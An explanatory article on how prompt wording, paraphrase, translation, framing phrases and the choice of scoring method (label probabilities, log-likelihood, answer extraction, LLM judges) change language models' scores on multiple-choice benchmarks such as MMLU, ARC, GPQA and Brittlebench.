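# How prompt wording, paraphrase and translation change language models' multiple-choice scores

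## What a multiple-choice score measures and how a prompt can change it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing such programs. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question has a few possible answers, one of which is correct. The score, called accuracy, is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Marking is easy because a script only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one.

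The model receives each question inside a prompt, which is text that someone wrote around the question, and the same question can fit into many prompts. Changing only the prompt can change accuracy, sometimes by a point and sometimes by most of the scale. Interpreting the change requires knowing which part of the prompt changed and what the model used it for.

### The parts of a prompt

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) collected 7,787 science questions from school tests. One of the shortest, about barometers, appears below in the kind of prompt that *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used for its benchmark, MMLU. The planet question above it is invented.

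```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about science.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Mars
(C) Mercury
(D) Earth
Answer: C

Which property of air does a barometer measure?
(A) speed
(B) pressure
(C) humidity
(D) temperature
Answer:
```

The top line is the instruction. The planet question is a worked example, which shows the model what a finished answer looks like. A prompt with five worked examples is "five-shot" and a prompt with none is "zero-shot". Hendrycks and colleagues used up to five, the same five for every question in a subject. The question under test follows, with four options labeled (A) to (D) so that the model can name an option without repeating it. The prompt ends with the answer cue, "Answer:", so that a single letter is the natural continuation.

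An item is one benchmark question with its options and its key, the correct answer, which here is B. The template is the fixed text around every item: the instruction, the option labels and the answer cue. A very large number of published scores can use the same template. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses item-by-item results from an archived public leaderboard for 4,272 models, which all answered MMLU in the same five-shot format.

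Prompt changes can alter different parts of a prompt. Replacing the top line with "Choose the correct option" changes the template. Adding "Please think carefully, this matters to me" introduces a framing phrase, which leaves the item's text unchanged. Rewording the question as "What atmospheric quantity does a barometer register?" is a paraphrase, which changes the item's wording but keeps its meaning and key. A translation replaces all of the item's words and, if the evaluator chooses, the template's as well.

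### Five benchmarks and their chance levels

The same few benchmarks recur in research on this subject. MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder successor by removing easy and faulty MMLU items, adding new ones and raising the number of options to as many as ten. ARC-Challenge contains the questions from Clark and colleagues' collection that both a search-based program and a word-association program got wrong. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA Diamond consists of science questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts did not, even with web access. Belebele tests reading. For *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues had human translators translate the same questions about short passages into many languages, including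 many low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models.

| Benchmark | Subject matter | Items | Options per item | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 14,079 in the test set | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 broader fields, more reasoning | 12,032 | up to 10 | 10% with all ten options |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 2,590 | 3 to 5, nearly always 4 | about 25% |
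| GPQA Diamond | biology, physics, chemistry | 198 | 4 | 25% |
| Belebele | reading comprehension, 122 language variants | 900 per variant | 4 | 25% |

Chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing. On MMLU-Pro it is about 11%, slightly higher than the usual figure of 10%, because only 83% of the items have all ten options and the average is 9.47.

### Models and their settings

Developers train a base model only to continue text. Given the prompt above, the model continues what looks like a marked test, where the most likely next text is a letter. It isn't obeying the instruction in any ordinary sense. If the worked example and the answer cue are removed, the most likely continuation may be another question.

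An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests. The training sets often phrase their tasks in many different ways, which is why Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found it odd that changing the template should hurt these models' performance. Evaluators tend to prompt base and instruction-tuned models differently. Bandarkar and colleagues gave base models five worked examples in English and gave instruction-tuned models only an instruction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, tests only instruction-tuned versions. When Wang and colleagues ran both versions of a model on MMLU-Pro with the same five-shot method, the instruction-tuned version scored somewhat higher, with 41.0% against 35.4% for Llama-3-8B and 56.2% against 52.8% for Llama-3-70B. Such a gap reflects both any effect of the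 extra training on the model's reasoning and how well the prompt suits each version.

Then there is the matter of how a model's probabilities become a written answer. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives B a probability of 50%, C 30%, and A and D 10% each. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable continuation, so the answer is B every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the answer is B on half of the runs. Temperature sets how adventurous the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one:

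- at *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they were, and B keeps its 50%;
- at *T* = 0.5 B rises to about 69%;
- as *T* approaches 0, B takes everything, which is why "temperature 0" and "greedy decoding" usually mean the same thing.

Evaluators currently use both settings. Hua and colleagues decode greedily. Epoch AI keeps each model's default temperature and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond to average out random variation between runs.

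A seed is a number that fixes a random choice so that others can repeat it exactly. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from choosing words, but the worked examples, the order of the options and the selection of items can still depend on a seed. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (a harness is the code that runs an evaluation), decoded greedily and still needed a fixed seed to draw up to 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks.

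### Where a correct answer can go missing

A model earns the point for the barometer item only if it understands the request, finds the answer, and expresses it in the form the scorer expects. Changing the prompt can disrupt any of these steps, and if the model loses the point, the score doesn't show which one failed.

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must first treat the prompt as a request to choose one of the listed options, a step that a person would hardly notice. Otherwise, it might explain the question's topic or add a fifth option. Worked examples in the prompt can make the task clearer. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the largest GPT-3 model, a base model, scored 43.9% on MMLU with examples and about 37.7% without them. Five solved college chemistry problems teach very little of the chemistry needed for the next hundred, so a good part of that six-point difference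 presumably came from clarifying the task.

The benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can find the answer, and changing the item's own words can make that harder. If the question asks which property of air "the instrument that Torricelli devised" measures, the key is still B, but the model needs an extra fact, so the paraphrase is a harder question. Changing the language can have a much bigger effect. On Belebele, where the passage contains everything needed, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model answered 90.9% of the English items correctly and averaged 47.7% over the other languages. The questions and worked examples were the same, so the most likely explanation is that the model could not read many of the passages well enough, though switching languages partway through the prompt may also have made the task less clear. Small errors that a person would easily overlook can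 also lower scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, stray spaces and similar damage to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change of this type lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the most harmful paraphrase.

A model can know the answer and still lose the point by expressing it in the wrong form. "It tells you how hard the atmosphere is pressing down" is a correct reply to the barometer question, but a script that searches for a letter will mark it wrong. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 each averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, where blind guessing would average 25%. Epoch AI's scorer awards no points unless the response contains "Answer:" and a letter in the required form, and these models often failed to write it. The valid-answer rate,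 the share of responses from which a scorer can read one of the offered options, is the number to watch for this problem.

A subtler failure occurs when the model writes a letter but cannot connect it to the option it favours. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) separates this failure from a lack of knowledge in two ways, using three sizes of Chinchilla models. It scores MMLU both by the option's letter and by the option's text. It also adds an artificial test that requires no factual knowledge, in which the question names a random token (a word or fragment) and the model only has to pick the label of the option containing it. A model that fails this test would do badly on any lettered test, however much it knew.

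### What guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

With *k* = 60% and four options, the model gets 60 points from what it knows and 10 from guessing a quarter of the remaining 40 correctly, so it scores 70%. With ten options, the same model scores 64%. A model that knows nothing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten. The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, which has four options, with scores between 24.9% and 26.0%.

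Guessing therefore makes the score change less than the share of items the model can solve. If a new prompt cuts that share from 60% to 40% on four-option items, the score falls only 15 points, from 70% to 55%. The formula is a simplification, because a real model may rule out two options and guess between the others, or favour one letter when it can't solve the item, but it is good enough to show the main difficulty.

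Suppose that changing only the answer cue makes one in five responses from the model that scores 70% unreadable to the scorer, spread evenly over right and wrong answers. If unreadable responses score zero, the model's accuracy drops to 56%. A different model whose responses are all readable, but which knows only 41% of the items and guesses the rest, also scores 56%. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Some scorers give unreadable responses partial credit on average. Wang and colleagues' scorer for MMLU-Pro picks an option at random when it finds no letter, so an unreadable response earns about a tenth of a point on average.

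### How single prompts lost their standing

In 2023 the standard practice was to report a score from one format, and the evidence against it was largely anecdotal. That June the researcher Armen Aghajanyan wrote that MMLU scores in the 40s had jumped by 6 to 10 points when the labels read "(A)" instead of "A". In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect systematically on 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and the rest classification. They kept the instruction's wording and the worked examples constant while varying separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering style. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove it. When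 one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores over plausible formats, and other evaluators soon called for the same with reworded instructions. Later work disputes how much of the effect came from the models, and Hua and colleagues traced much of it to the scoring.

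Sclar and colleagues' own results give some reason for the doubt. In one task, the model sorts short passages into four types of stereotype, and two of the formats differ only in whether a colon follows the words "passage" and "answer". When the scorer compared the probabilities of the valid answers, the version with colons scored 4.3% and the version without them 82.6%. When the scorer instead checked how the model's written output began, the order reversed, with 61.2% for the version with colons and 33.2% for the one without. Because the effect of the colons reversed with the scoring rule, it is very unlikely that they changed the model's grasp of stereotypes. For the Falcon models, accuracy under the second rule correlated closely with the share of valid answers (0.93 to 0.96), so the low-scoring formats were mostly those in which the model had not given any of the options. The correlation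 was weaker for the LLaMA-2 models (0.64 to 0.76), so other factors may also have affected their accuracy. When a change of prompt lowers a score, the model may have become less able to do the task, or the scoring method may have failed to capture its answer.

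## How to score answers from base and instruction-tuned models

A scoring method is a rule for deciding which option a model chose. Of the four in common use, two use the model's probabilities before it writes anything, and two use the text it writes. Different methods can give different answers for the same model on the same item.

### One item, several marks

In this example, an instruction-tuned model gets the barometer item again, with option B lengthened to "atmospheric pressure" and no worked examples. The probabilities below are illustrative.

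The method that needs the least compute compares the probabilities of the option labels. The software runs the model once on the prompt and picks whichever of the letters A to D is most likely to come straight after "Answer:". Suppose the question asks what a barometer measures, and option A is "speed". The model gives "A" a probability of 40%, "The" 30% and "B" 15%, with very little for "C" and "D". The scorer picks option A and marks the item wrong, even though the "A" was an article and the model's full answer would have been "A barometer measures atmospheric pressure".

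The second method compares the probabilities of the options' texts. In the usual version, the prompt contains only the question. The software places each option in turn after "Answer:" and calculates the model's probability of writing it. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the software adds up their logarithms. The total is the phrase's log-likelihood. Log-likelihood scoring means choosing the most probable option, whether by label or by text. If "temperature" has a log-likelihood of −2.5 and "atmospheric pressure" has −3.0, the scorer picks "temperature" (D), which is wrong again. This is partly because "atmospheric pressure" is longer, and an extra token can never raise the total.

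Length normalization divides an option's total log-likelihood by its number of tokens or characters. If each word counts as one token, "atmospheric pressure" now scores −1.5 and "temperature" still scores −2.5, so the model gets the question right. Dividing by characters also favours the right answer, at −0.15 against −0.23. Length normalization can overcorrect, because it raises the score of any long option whose later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones, as "pressure" is from "atmospheric". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead subtracts the log-likelihood that the option would have without the question, so that phrases don't score higher just because they are common.

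Answer extraction searches the model's written response for an option. Suppose the model writes "A barometer measures atmospheric pressure, so the answer is (B)." A script that takes the first standalone capital letter returns A, one that looks for a letter after "the answer is" returns B, and one that accepts only the form "Answer: B" returns nothing. In the last method, a second language model, the judge, is given the question, the response and the answer key, and is asked whether the response matches the key.

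| Scoring method | Option it reads | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | A | wrong |
| Probability of the option's text | D | wrong |
| The same, divided by tokens or characters | B | right |
| Written answer, first capital letter standing alone | A | wrong |
| Written answer, letter after "the answer is" | B | right |
| Written answer, accepted only as "Answer: B" | none | no credit |
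| Written answer, read by a judge | B | right |

The choice of scoring rule can change a whole benchmark's score as much as a new model would. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) scored a small English model on ARC-Easy, the easier part of Clark and colleagues' science questions. With only the scoring calculation changed, the model got 71.6% by plain log-likelihood of the option text, 66.6% after division by characters, 65.7% after division by tokens and 61.2% with PMI.

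Scores also depend on whether the model sees the list of options. A question such as "Which of these is the best conductor?" is hard to answer without them. Borchmann (2025) argues that ARC-Challenge seemed harder than ARC-Easy for modern models mainly because the usual scoring kept them from comparing the options, and that showing the options together gives better-than-human results on OpenbookQA, another school science test. Two published ARC-Challenge scores are therefore comparable only if both evaluators showed the options or both hid them.

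### When the wording of an option decides

Scoring by option text favours a model that happens to assign high probability to the benchmark author's wording, and dividing by length does not remove this bias.

To measure this, Janeiro and colleagues trained models on the same content in different wording. They trained one English model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary web documents, and another of the same size on those documents after machine translation into Spanish and back. Under ordinary scoring, the first model did better on ARC-Easy (72.3% to 70.0%) and on HellaSwag (44.5% to 40.1%), a test of picking the most likely continuation of a short text. They also trained English and Spanish models of three sizes on English and Spanish versions of the same documents. They tested each model on MMLU in its own language, and the English models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher.

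Their remedy, ParaEval, scores several phrasings of every option. A language model writes five paraphrases of each one, right and wrong alike. A script then removes duplicates and any paraphrase that coincides with a phrasing of a different option. Each option keeps the score of its best phrasing:

score(option) = the highest log P(phrasing | question) among its phrasings

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Treating all options alike is essential. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the correct option with its best-scoring paraphrase, the small English model gained about 8 points on ARC-Easy, and when they paraphrased only the wrong options, it lost about 12. Some of this change is automatic, because an option's best score across six wordings can't be lower than its score with any one of them.

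With ParaEval, the gap between the two English models shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag it reversed, from 4.4 points in favor of one model to 1.3 in favor of the other. The English–Spanish gap on MMLU fell to about half a point at every model size. Averaging over phrasings instead of taking the best one did not work, and left a gap of 4.8 points between the small English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy. An average measures whether all the phrasings are natural to the model, which is a stricter requirement than knowing the answer.

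ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. For the small English model on ARC-Easy, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. Some wrong options had apparently been easy to rule out only because of their awkward wording in the benchmark.

How much this shows depends on whether the paired models really know the same things. Translation may have lost some content or made it harder to learn, in which case part of the original gap was real and ParaEval hides it. Janeiro and colleagues also have supporting evidence that doesn't depend on ParaEval. When the small English and Spanish models wrote out their answers to ARC-Easy after five worked examples, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. But on TriviaQA, where models write short answers to trivia questions, the small English model stayed 4.4 points ahead even after the scorer accepted more phrasings of each answer. ParaEval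 is a good check whenever someone compares models by option text, and it takes little compute. It roughly triples the amount of text to score, and a run with an 8-billion-parameter model took 55 seconds instead of 23 on eight GPUs.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scorer

Hua and colleagues tested whether models would still be sensitive to the template when the scoring method changed. They used seven instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of their six benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and OpenbookQA are multiple-choice, while NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA require written answers. Each benchmark had 12 templates. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, eight templates labelled the options with letters and four with numbers, and five of the 12 required a set phrase such as "I have chosen option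 [choice]".

One study scored four open models on multiple-choice items by log-likelihood, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge written answers from all seven of its models. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also changed less from template to template with the judge. The average correlation between rankings from pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond.

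A score of 0.25 is chance level, and the new template probably didn't make Gemma-2 that much worse at school science. The set phrases may explain the score. If a prompt asks for "I have chosen option [choice]", the natural first word is "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that point contain little information about the model's choice. Hua and colleagues also tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the judge cut its standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised its mean accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the judge's steadier results are not simply due to improvements in recent models.

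A judge may not always be necessary. In the comparison on multiple-choice items, the model wrote its answer and a judge then read it, so the gain may not be due to the judge alone. Hua and colleagues did not try answer extraction on those items, and a good extraction script might have achieved much of the same gain. Their results on MATH suggest this, because rules that recognise equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both.

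For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 80% of the OpenbookQA questions, but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Gemma-2 therefore got almost half of those GPQA questions right under some templates and wrong under others. They take the human check as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which fairly describes the averages but not the individual GPQA answers.

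Average accuracy can stay stable while many answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose 95 of GPQA Diamond's 198 items behaved like independent coin tosses whenever the template changed. The number of these items answered correctly would have a standard deviation of √(95 × 0.25), or about 4.9 items, which is 2.5 points of accuracy. Finding out whether a prompt changes a model's answers therefore requires comparing them item by item.

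### What a judge can get wrong

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with the students, with Cohen's kappa between 0.98 and 1.00 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On NarrativeQA, where answers are free text about a story, kappa was 0.67. It is much easier to decide whether a response chose option B than whether two descriptions of a plot mean the same thing.

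Even so, the judge can add variation. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge hardly changed the results for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Both judges presumably read the same responses, so most of that apparent prompt sensitivity came from the judging.

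*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that changing the judge's prompt substantially affected the quality of its verdicts, while changing its temperature had little effect. Quality suffered most on a task where checking an answer takes some computation, so the problem should be smaller for multiple-choice items. Hua and colleagues' prompt told the judge to consider only the final selected answer and not to answer the question itself. It is also sensible to show the judge the options with their labels exactly as the model saw them, so that it can match an answer like "Option 2" to its text.

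Scoring with LLM judges requires more caution in other languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges rating the safety of responses were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another across languages. Raw agreement overstated their reliability. If 90% of responses are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with a human 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Using a panel of judges doesn't fix this if they make different mistakes for reasons nobody has checked.

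Models that only extract the chosen option also make mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared label probabilities, pattern-matching scripts and extraction by language models with human readings, and found systematic errors in the language models' extractions. It is reasonable to run a simple script first, send only the responses it cannot parse to a judge, and have a person check a sample of both from every prompt variant. The sample need not be very large. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), an annotator marked 100 responses from each of three models on each of four benchmarks, and the developers then compared a script and a judge with those 1,200 marks.

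### Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Probability methods suit base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for evaluators to interpret their free-text answers, so they ranked the options by probability instead. When the prompt includes worked examples, the next token is almost certain to be an option letter, so the letters' probabilities show which option the model prefers. If a small base model can't yet connect letters to options, evaluators can score the probability of each option's text instead.

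Instruction-tuned models are better scored on their written answers. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024; not the MMLU-Pro team) points out that these models may begin with "Sure" or refuse, so the first token may not match the answer a user would read. In *Look at the Text*, written answers generally scored higher on MMLU than first-token probabilities did. Instruction tuning seems to make other probability-based measures less reliable too. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, ranked base models much as a benchmark did but was unreliable for their instruction-tuned versions.

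The two kinds of model are also suited to different input. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A chat template is the code that puts a prompt into this layout. Without the template, an instruction-tuned model receives input in a format that its later training did not use, but a base model given the template receives markers that it may never have learned to interpret. Leaving out worked examples puts the base model at a disadvantage, since only the instruction-tuned model has learned to follow an instruction without them.

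Some evaluators defend using the same plain prompt for base and instruction-tuned models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which presents a method for tracing which models descend from which, reports that the method worked 1% to 3% better without chat templates and describes the shared plain format as fairer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually substantially. This would be expected if the scorer reads only the first token, because the chat template makes a model more likely to start a sentence than to give a bare letter. The same template might well raise scores based on written answers.

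The prompt format can change the size of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models without changing which does better. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models by how far their probabilities favoured the preferred of two responses. The instruction-tuned version did better at every size, both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, but for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models the average margin was much larger with the chat template.

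Evaluation settings can also affect which model scores higher. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Without worked examples, the base model solved 90.8% and the instruction-tuned model about 33 points less. With eight examples, the base model solved 95.4% and the instruction-tuned model 91.5%. The gap also depended on the grader. On MATH-500, a harder set, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under the standard grader but by only 0.8 under one that parses mathematical notation. Munjal and colleagues generated attempts differently for each kind of model, so their results do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

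Since no single format is neutral, it is best to run more than one:

| Run | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same scoring | plain prompt, five examples, label probabilities | plain prompt, five examples, label probabilities |
| Same examples, written answers | plain prompt, five examples, extraction | chat template, the same five examples, extraction |
| Each in its usual format | plain prompt, five examples, label probabilities | chat template, instruction only, extraction |

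A lead that one version holds in all three runs probably comes from the model. If the order changes between runs, the result depends on the format, and the report should name the format that produced it. Every score from written answers should appear with its valid-answer rate. The examples and the answer cue should be in the language of the test. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced the English "Question" and "Answer" with Spanish words, their small Spanish base model's score on ARC-Easy rose from 66.3% to 67.6%, and with five Spanish examples it reached 70.6%.

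### Does instruction tuning make scores steadier?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, introduced an index that ignores whether answers are correct. Take two prompts with the same meaning and the response that the model writes to one of them. Then calculate how much the probability of that response changes when the other prompt takes the first one's place:

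change = |log P(response \| new prompt) − log P(response \| original prompt)| / number of tokens

POSIX is the average of this quantity over all pairs of prompts and all questions. A value of 0 means that rewording does not change the probabilities, and a value of 1.1 means that the probability per token typically changes by a factor of about three. The index can therefore be high for a model that always gives the same answer but with varying confidence.

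Chatterjee and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models on MMLU, without worked examples. When the template changed, three of the four instruction-tuned versions were less sensitive than their base models. Llama-2-7B's sensitivity score fell from 1.12 to 0.81 with tuning, while Mistral-7B's rose from 1.22 to 1.46. When the question's wording changed, three of the four instruction-tuned versions were more sensitive than their base models, but the differences were small except for OLMo-7B, whose score rose from 0.19 to 0.83. All eight models were more sensitive to template changes than to paraphrases.

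Later studies have found that instruction tuning can make models either more or less sensitive to prompt changes. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) applied POSIX to open-ended requests and found that conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU. They masked words in each item to estimate how combinations of words affect the probability of the correct answer, then measured how much those effects changed between templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The effects changed less in almost all instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. This largely agrees with Chatterjee and colleagues' results for templates. Qin and colleagues also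 found instruction-tuned models steadier when they paraphrased open-ended requests, which conflicts with Chatterjee and colleagues' results for rewording.

Training an instruction-tuned model further on one task can make its scores less sensitive to the instruction's wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained instruction-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Across ten rewordings of the instruction, the standard deviation of their ranking scores fell by 54% to 71% for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores already varied little before this training, and the changes in that variation were indistinguishable from zero.

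Choi also found that the scoring method can reverse the apparent effect of training. On a second task, deciding whether a product is relevant to a search, the 8-billion-parameter model's written answers became more sensitive to the instruction after training. Their standard deviation rose from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the training instruction. With label probabilities, the standard deviation was 1.4 points before training and 1.2 or 1.4 after. On average, over 99.8% of the written answers were valid, so unreadable responses cannot explain the difference. However, the changes are half a point or less, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them.

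The content of the tuning data may matter more than whether a model has been instruction-tuned at all. When Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B only on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice tasks in many templates, its sensitivity to templates on MMLU fell to 0.23, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary chat version. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), robustness grew with the number of training templates before levelling off. Picking one supposedly good template for training gave no stable benefit across models. In the same experiments, training methods differed less when the scorer ranked the given options than when it compared written answers with a reference.

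Adding a worked example to the prompt is the most dependable way to reduce sensitivity without retraining the model. Qin and colleagues found that, for most models, sensitivity dropped most between no examples and one. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, one example cut sensitivity to templates from 1.22 to 0.20 in the base Mistral-7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 in the instruction-tuned version. Comparing the two with one example would therefore make the base model look far less sensitive, while the gap without examples is modest.

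## How to test changes to the instruction and the surrounding framing

An evaluator can reword the instruction or add a polite request, a persona or stray characters without changing the item, so the question gets no harder. The score may still change because the prompt is longer, because the new sentence implies a second request, or because the scorer fails to find some answers. The experiment needs a control for each possibility.

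### Setting up the comparison

A set of framing phrases for the barometer item could look like this. Each has ten words and stands on its own line above the instruction.

| Condition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Baseline | none |
| Neutral | The following item comes from a set of school questions. |
| Politeness | Could you please help me by answering the following question? |
| Flattery | You are the best at this and always impress me. |
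| Urgency | I have very little time left and need this now. |
| Persona | You are an experienced physics teacher at a large school. |

The score gap between the baseline and the neutral sentence is the effect of adding any sentence, and the gap between the neutral and flattering sentences is the effect of flattery. Sentences with equal word counts have only roughly equal token counts, so it helps to count tokens with each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It is better to test two or three neutral sentences than one, because if their scores differ from one another as much as the scores for the polite and flattering sentences do, the experiment has found no effect of tone.

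Published experiments often lack one of these controls. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used the bare item as their neutral tone, so their comparison of neutral with very polite prompts mixes the effect of tone with the effect of adding a sentence. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, wrote seven prefixes of about 20 words each, from sycophantic to threatening, but had no condition without a prefix.

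Some of Kumar and Dobariya's prefixes also contained instructions. The neutral one included a request for "the single letter", and the rude one included an order to leave out extra text and answer immediately. A fixed system message (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message) included a request for step-by-step reasoning. If the rude prefix lowers a score, the cause could be the rudeness or the request to hurry. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by removing any mention of length, speed or format from their phrases. This is harder when testing urgency, because urgent phrases are meant to convey hurry, but the length of the responses helps explain a change in score.

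The phrase should stay in the same position throughout, because moving it from the system message to the user's message is a second change. With a base model, the safest place is above the worked examples, because a phrase between the last example and the test item interrupts the pattern the model is continuing.

Tests of instruction wording should also keep the rest of the prompt fixed. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) wrote three versions of the opening line for each task and left the item, the request for a single letter and the answer cue unchanged. They scored by label probabilities, so no response could be invalid. This removes extraction errors, but it also hides whether a wording would have made the model refuse or ramble.

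Farajidizaji and Raina also gave the models the same items with an instruction to choose an *incorrect* option. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) still chose the correct option for 80% of the items it had got right under the ordinary instruction. The 27-billion-parameter model did so for 0.5%. A model that ignores its instruction will look stable when the instruction is reworded, so this check is useful before calling a small model robust.

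### Brittlebench

For the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues at Meta applied 15 changes, in four groups:

- word-level changes: typos, missing function words, merged words, split words, runs of extra spaces, and spaces around punctuation;
- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text;
- augmentation: a persona, an emotional phrase, or a paraphrase with added explanation;
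- paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

Only the padding, the persona and the emotional phrase leave the item's wording unchanged. The six multiple-choice benchmarks were MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The table shows each model's average accuracy on them without worked examples, then the points it lost under each group of changes.

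| Model | Unchanged prompt | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
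| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

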